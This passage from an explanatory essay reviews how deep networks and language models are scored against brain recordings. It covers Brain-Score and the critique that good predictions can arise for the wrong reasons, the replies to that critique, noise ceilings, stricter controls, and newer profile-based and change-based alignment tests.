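The corrected score can sound more impressive than the raw result. With a raw correlation of 0.42, the model accounts for about 18% (0.42²) of the variation in the recordings. The corrected score of 0.70 means it accounts for 49% (0.70²) of the variation that isn't noise.

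### Brain-Score

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues used linear prediction to compare networks with recordings from macaques. They had optimised the networks to recognise objects, not to match neural recordings, yet networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex better. This suggested that researchers could find good models of the visual system by building better object recognisers.

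Brain-Score, a public benchmark introduced in 2018, ranks networks by combining several tests of how well they predict neural activity and behaviour. One of the IT tests uses thousands of images of objects that vary in size, position and orientation, shown on unrelated backgrounds. Researchers had submitted more than 200 networks by the time Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) criticised this approach in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*.

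### Good predictions for the wrong reasons

Bowers and colleagues argue that a network can predict brain activity well without working like a brain. They borrow the example of a digital clock that perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two have very different mechanisms.

The two XOR networks show how this can happen. Suppose we treat the original network as the brain and try to predict its unit h1, which equals x + y for these inputs, from the alternative network's hidden units, ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x). If we present only the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), these two units sum to 0, 1 and 1, which matches h1 exactly and gives a perfect score, although the networks use different methods. For the input (1, 1), h1 is 2 but the prediction is 0.

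Photographs can leave similar gaps, because some properties nearly always occur together. Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, at a location that depended on the object's category. A network learned to classify the objects from the patches. The researchers then compared the network with recordings from macaque IT. When categories with similar responses in IT had patches close together, the network's RSA score was as high as that of networks trained on ordinary photographs. Other arrangements lowered the score.

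Texture may cause the same problem in ordinary photographs. If a picture combines the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people usually see a cat, but many networks rely on the texture and classify it as an elephant. A normal photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a unit that responds to fur could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the outline.

A high score may also reflect how many different patterns a network's activity contains. One study found that networks whose activity varied along more independent directions better predicted activity in visual areas, even after the researchers accounted for differences in training and layer size. Such networks give a linear model more patterns to combine, whether or not they process images as a brain does. Even untrained networks often predict brain activity fairly well.

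Bowers and colleagues also thought the benchmark had too little data. Its IT score relied on three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. Networks' scores on two tests for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, had a correlation of only 0.42. One network ranked in the top 10 on one test, with a score of 0.783, and outside the top 110 on the other, with a score of 0.245.

They recommend controlled experiments, which change one property at a time and check whether networks and people respond in the same way. Brain-Score includes data from one such experiment, which compared photographs with line drawings, but it averages the results over all conditions, so the score doesn't show how a network responded to the change.

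### The replies

In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) defended benchmarks. They argued that a model of vision must accept images as input, which many psychological theories cannot do, and that networks are the best available models that can. A separate theory for each visual effect would cover only a tiny fraction of possible images. They had also begun adding the critics' preferred experiments to Brain-Score. On one of these, a test of whether a model recognises objects by the arrangement of their parts, some networks came within the noise ceiling of the human data.

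In another reply, published with the Bowers article, Tal Golan and others described neural networks as a language for stating hypotheses. If one network fails, that refutes one hypothesis and may help researchers build a better network. For example, after researchers discovered that networks rely on texture, they developed training methods that make networks rely more on larger-scale structure.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues replied in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* that they had never proposed abandoning neural networks. They also noted that DiCarlo and colleagues had not addressed their main objection, that properties which occur together can produce good predictions. They added that the original study of how people use the arrangement of parts had tested four networks, none of which matched people.

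A related claim is that networks predict IT largely because they process the background of an image. Feather and colleagues replied that neurons in IT also respond to properties unrelated to an object's category, so a good model of IT should capture some of that processing. This is a fair answer about backgrounds, but it doesn't apply to the pixel patches, which had no role in the monkeys' vision.

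The two sides are partly defending different claims. DiCarlo and colleagues gave good reasons to believe that a network can be the best available predictor of IT activity, but high scores alone don't establish that it recognises objects in the way a monkey does.

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) later measured how often the best-scoring model is the wrong one. They used human choices instead of brain recordings. People had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million of these choices using linear weights. They then used each network in turn to generate artificial choices, about as variable as the human ones, and fitted all 20 networks to those from scratch.

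The network that had generated the choices should have predicted them best, but it did so in fewer than 80% of the simulations, even with millions of choices to learn from. Guessing would have picked the right network 5% of the time, so the method is informative but unreliable. Real comparisons are harder, because none of the candidate networks is likely to be the true model of the brain.

### Using another brain as the standard

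Like Cao and Yamins, Feather and colleagues judge models against how well one animal's brain predicts another's. If one animal's brain predicts another's with a corrected score of only 0.75, a network that scores 0.70 reaches 93% of that level. A model passes their "NeuroAI Turing Test" if it differs from the animals no more than they differ from one another. A model of a whole organism would also have to match the organism's behaviour.

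Their survey of earlier results shows that success depends heavily on the brain area:

| Area | Best models compared with another brain |
|---|---|
| Macaque IT, standard object images | About 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex | Nearly 90% |
| Medial entorhinal cortex in rodents | Close |
| Dorsomedial frontal cortex in primates | Far below |

Feather and colleagues conclude that visual neuroscientists need new benchmarks more than slightly better scores on the existing ones.

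A model can pass the test only if a statistical comparison finds no difference between its distances from the animals and the animals' distances from each other. This is easy when there are few animals. With three animals, there are three distances of each kind. Even if all the model's distances are larger, a rank test gives a probability no lower than 1 in 20, which the test would not count as a difference at the usual 5% threshold. The test therefore also requires that the model's distances are not systematically larger. This would exclude an obviously poor model, but more animals are still needed to detect smaller differences.

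In April 2026 Höfling and colleagues extended the test to relationships between brain areas. They used brain scans of 10 people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos, and compared 19 visual areas with 47 networks. Several very different networks predicted brain activity about as well as another person's brain did and were effectively tied, including some trained on videos, some on captioned images and one on three-dimensional scenes.

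To separate the tied networks, Höfling and colleagues used each area of one person's brain to predict every area of another's. This gave each area a profile of scores, which was very similar from person to person. The researchers then calculated the same kind of profile for the network layer that best matched each area.

For example, suppose one person's V1 predicts an early, a middle and a late area of another person's brain with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Network A scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, while network B scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. Both networks predict the early area equally well, but network A's profile has a correlation of 1 with V1's, and network B's has a correlation of 0. Network B is not a good model of V1 because it predicts the late area much better than V1 does.

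Höfling and colleagues did this mainly with RSA, which had left more room for improvement. No network matched the brain's profiles as well as another brain did. The networks with the highest overall scores, the video-trained V-JEPA 2 family, had low profile similarity for most areas. These networks may be good tools for predicting brain activity without being good models of how the areas work.

### Controls for language models

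Scores for how well language models predict brain activity need careful controls because language and brain recordings both change over time, and two slowly drifting signals can correlate by chance. For example, one researcher showed that the activity of neurons in a mouse's brain correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

A low noise ceiling can also make the results sound stronger than they are. Bowers and colleagues discuss a 2021 study which reported that language models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in responses to written sentences. In three of its four datasets, the explainable part was only 4% to 10% of the total variation. The models also predicted activity outside the brain's language network, in some analyses better than they predicted activity within it.

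Jia (2026) tested language models against stricter controls in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* One control shifted a model's activity in time relative to the recordings. The shift keeps the slow changes in the signal but breaks the link between each word and the brain's response to it. If the shifted version predicts the recordings equally well, the original score is not evidence that the model processes words as the brain does. Other controls used random features or shuffled the order of the words.

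Jia also compared profiles across brain recording sites and removed candidate mechanisms from the models' features to see whether predictions got worse in the expected places. The main data came from three datasets of brain recordings from people listening to natural language.

| Evidence | Comparisons | Positive by a looser rule | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of new recordings | 414 | 196 | 0 |
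| Profiles across recording sites | 2,304 | 1,224 | 0 |
| Effect of removing a mechanism | 4,320 | 2,710 | 0 |

Such a complete failure could mean the tests were impossible to pass. Jia checked this by substituting a brain recording for the model. In one collection, profiles from one recording session matched those from another and passed the test. In a second collection, profiles from different people did not pass, so the profile test may not be sensitive enough for those data.

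Only 35 of the 414 prediction tests had a positive raw correlation before any controls, so most of the models' features were poor predictors. This is another reason not to generalise from the study, which shows that looser rules can produce false positives but provides less evidence about models that predict brain activity well. Jia likewise limits the conclusion to the study's data and features.

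### Comparing changes between stimuli

Two systems may give similar scores overall and still respond differently to particular changes. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) tests whether the change from one picture to another has matching effects in a brain and a network.

Suppose the picture being shown changes from a stone to a frog. This changes the brain's state, and a translation rule learned from other pictures converts that change into a predicted change in the network. The test compares this prediction with the change the network should show, then does the same in the other direction. Dividing the average mismatch by the mismatch for shuffled pairs gives a score of 0 for a perfect match and 1 for chance.

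Kamitani illustrated the method with a simulated brain that represented five properties: horizontal position, vertical position, size, angle and colour. One model represented only the two positions, and another only the other three properties. A standard measure of correlation gave both models 0.99, but the new score distinguished them. It gave the position model about 0.02 for position and 0.57 for the other properties, and the reverse for the other model.

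Kamitani then analysed brain scans of five people who had looked at photographs, along with three networks trained to recognise images. The 50 test photographs made 2,450 ordered pairs. Lower scores meant closer matches, and the best match was for animacy, the difference between living and non-living things, which scored 0.39. The next-best property scored 0.52. Changes in meaning matched best between later visual areas and deeper layers, while simple visual changes matched best between early areas and shallow layers.

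This is more specific than a single alignment score, but it is still a correlation. The method estimates each change from differences between photographs, using a third system, such as a network trained on images and captions, to define what changed. It does not replace a stone with a frog in the same photograph while keeping everything else the same. Photographs of animals may also differ from other photographs in texture and background, so the objection about properties that occur together still applies.

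### Do different networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that highly capable networks are converging on a shared "platonic" representation. The idea is plausible because networks trained on data from the same world encounter the same regularities. It also fits the contravariance principle, the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

Some evidence supports it. The networks that tied in Höfling and colleagues' comparison had different designs and training tasks. The seven language models trained on Othello represented the board in similar ways. In object recognition, networks trained on much larger sets of images made errors more like people's, although Bowers and colleagues note that a substantial gap remained.

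Other evidence suggests that networks can become less like the brain as they improve. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, argue that the mismatch between human and network strategies is getting worse as networks grow. According to Höfling and colleagues, better performance no longer goes with closer brain alignment in recent networks. Feather and colleagues add that the best way to represent the world depends on a system's constraints, which differ between brains and computers. Networks could therefore become more similar to one another without becoming more similar to brains.

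Höfling and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both sets of findings. Natural images contain strong regularities, so brains and networks may share general-purpose visual features. They could still use those features differently to recognise an object. An intermediate alignment score might then mostly reflect the shared features, which would be a real similarity but a much narrower one than a shared method of seeing.

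### From similar activity to similar causes

Feather and colleagues place behavioural similarity at Marr's computational level and similarity of internal representations at the algorithmic level. But an algorithm also includes the steps that create and use those representations, and most alignment scores don't test those steps.

| Comparison | What a match can show | Level of analysis |
|---|---|---|
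| Behaviour | Both systems give similar answers | Computational |
| Linear prediction | A weighted sum of units can reproduce the recordings | Algorithmic, representations only |
| RSA | Both systems treat the same stimuli as similar | Algorithmic, representations only |
| Profiles across areas | An area and a layer relate similarly to other areas | Algorithmic, including some of the organisation |
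| Changes between stimuli | Both systems register the same differences | Algorithmic, representations only |

None of these matches establishes similarity at the implementation level, since a unit can predict a neuron without working like one.

A network trained directly on brain recordings shows why the steps need separate tests. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined a leading model of the mouse visual system. It predicted neurons' responses to videos well, but its early layers differed greatly from the retina. They mixed stimuli that the retina separates, and some of their units, unlike retinal neurons, responded strongly to everything. A later stage, which carries information forward in time, was more like the visual cortex. The final stage fitted individual neurons by combining many specialised features, a method that Bertram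 and colleagues considered biologically implausible.

Controlled changes to the stimuli can reveal such differences. Because a network accepts any image, researchers can create pictures that two models would classify differently, or pictures that produce the same response in a network but look different to a person. If a network predicts the brain's responses to these pictures as well as it does for ordinary photographs, its success is less likely to be explained by properties that usually occur together in photographs.

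Another approach is to put brain activity into a network. In a 2022 experiment that Bowers and colleagues discuss, Sexton and Love replaced a layer's activity with translated brain activity from people viewing the same images. The network still recognised objects more often than chance, but its accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one test and from about 58% to under 2% in another. The result suggests that the network could use some of the information in the brain activity, but it doesn't show that the brain and the network represent that information in the same way, because the translation could turn information about shape into something that works as texture.

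A stronger test would change both systems. Researchers could temporarily silence a group of neurons in a monkey, remove the corresponding part of the network's activity, and check whether both then made mistakes on the same pictures. They would need to set the mapping between neurons and units beforehand, since an overly flexible mapping can make almost any two systems appear to match. If the effects agreed across many interventions, that would support the claim that the matched parts do the same job. Researchers can rarely silence neurons in people, so this test is much harder to apply to language than to vision.
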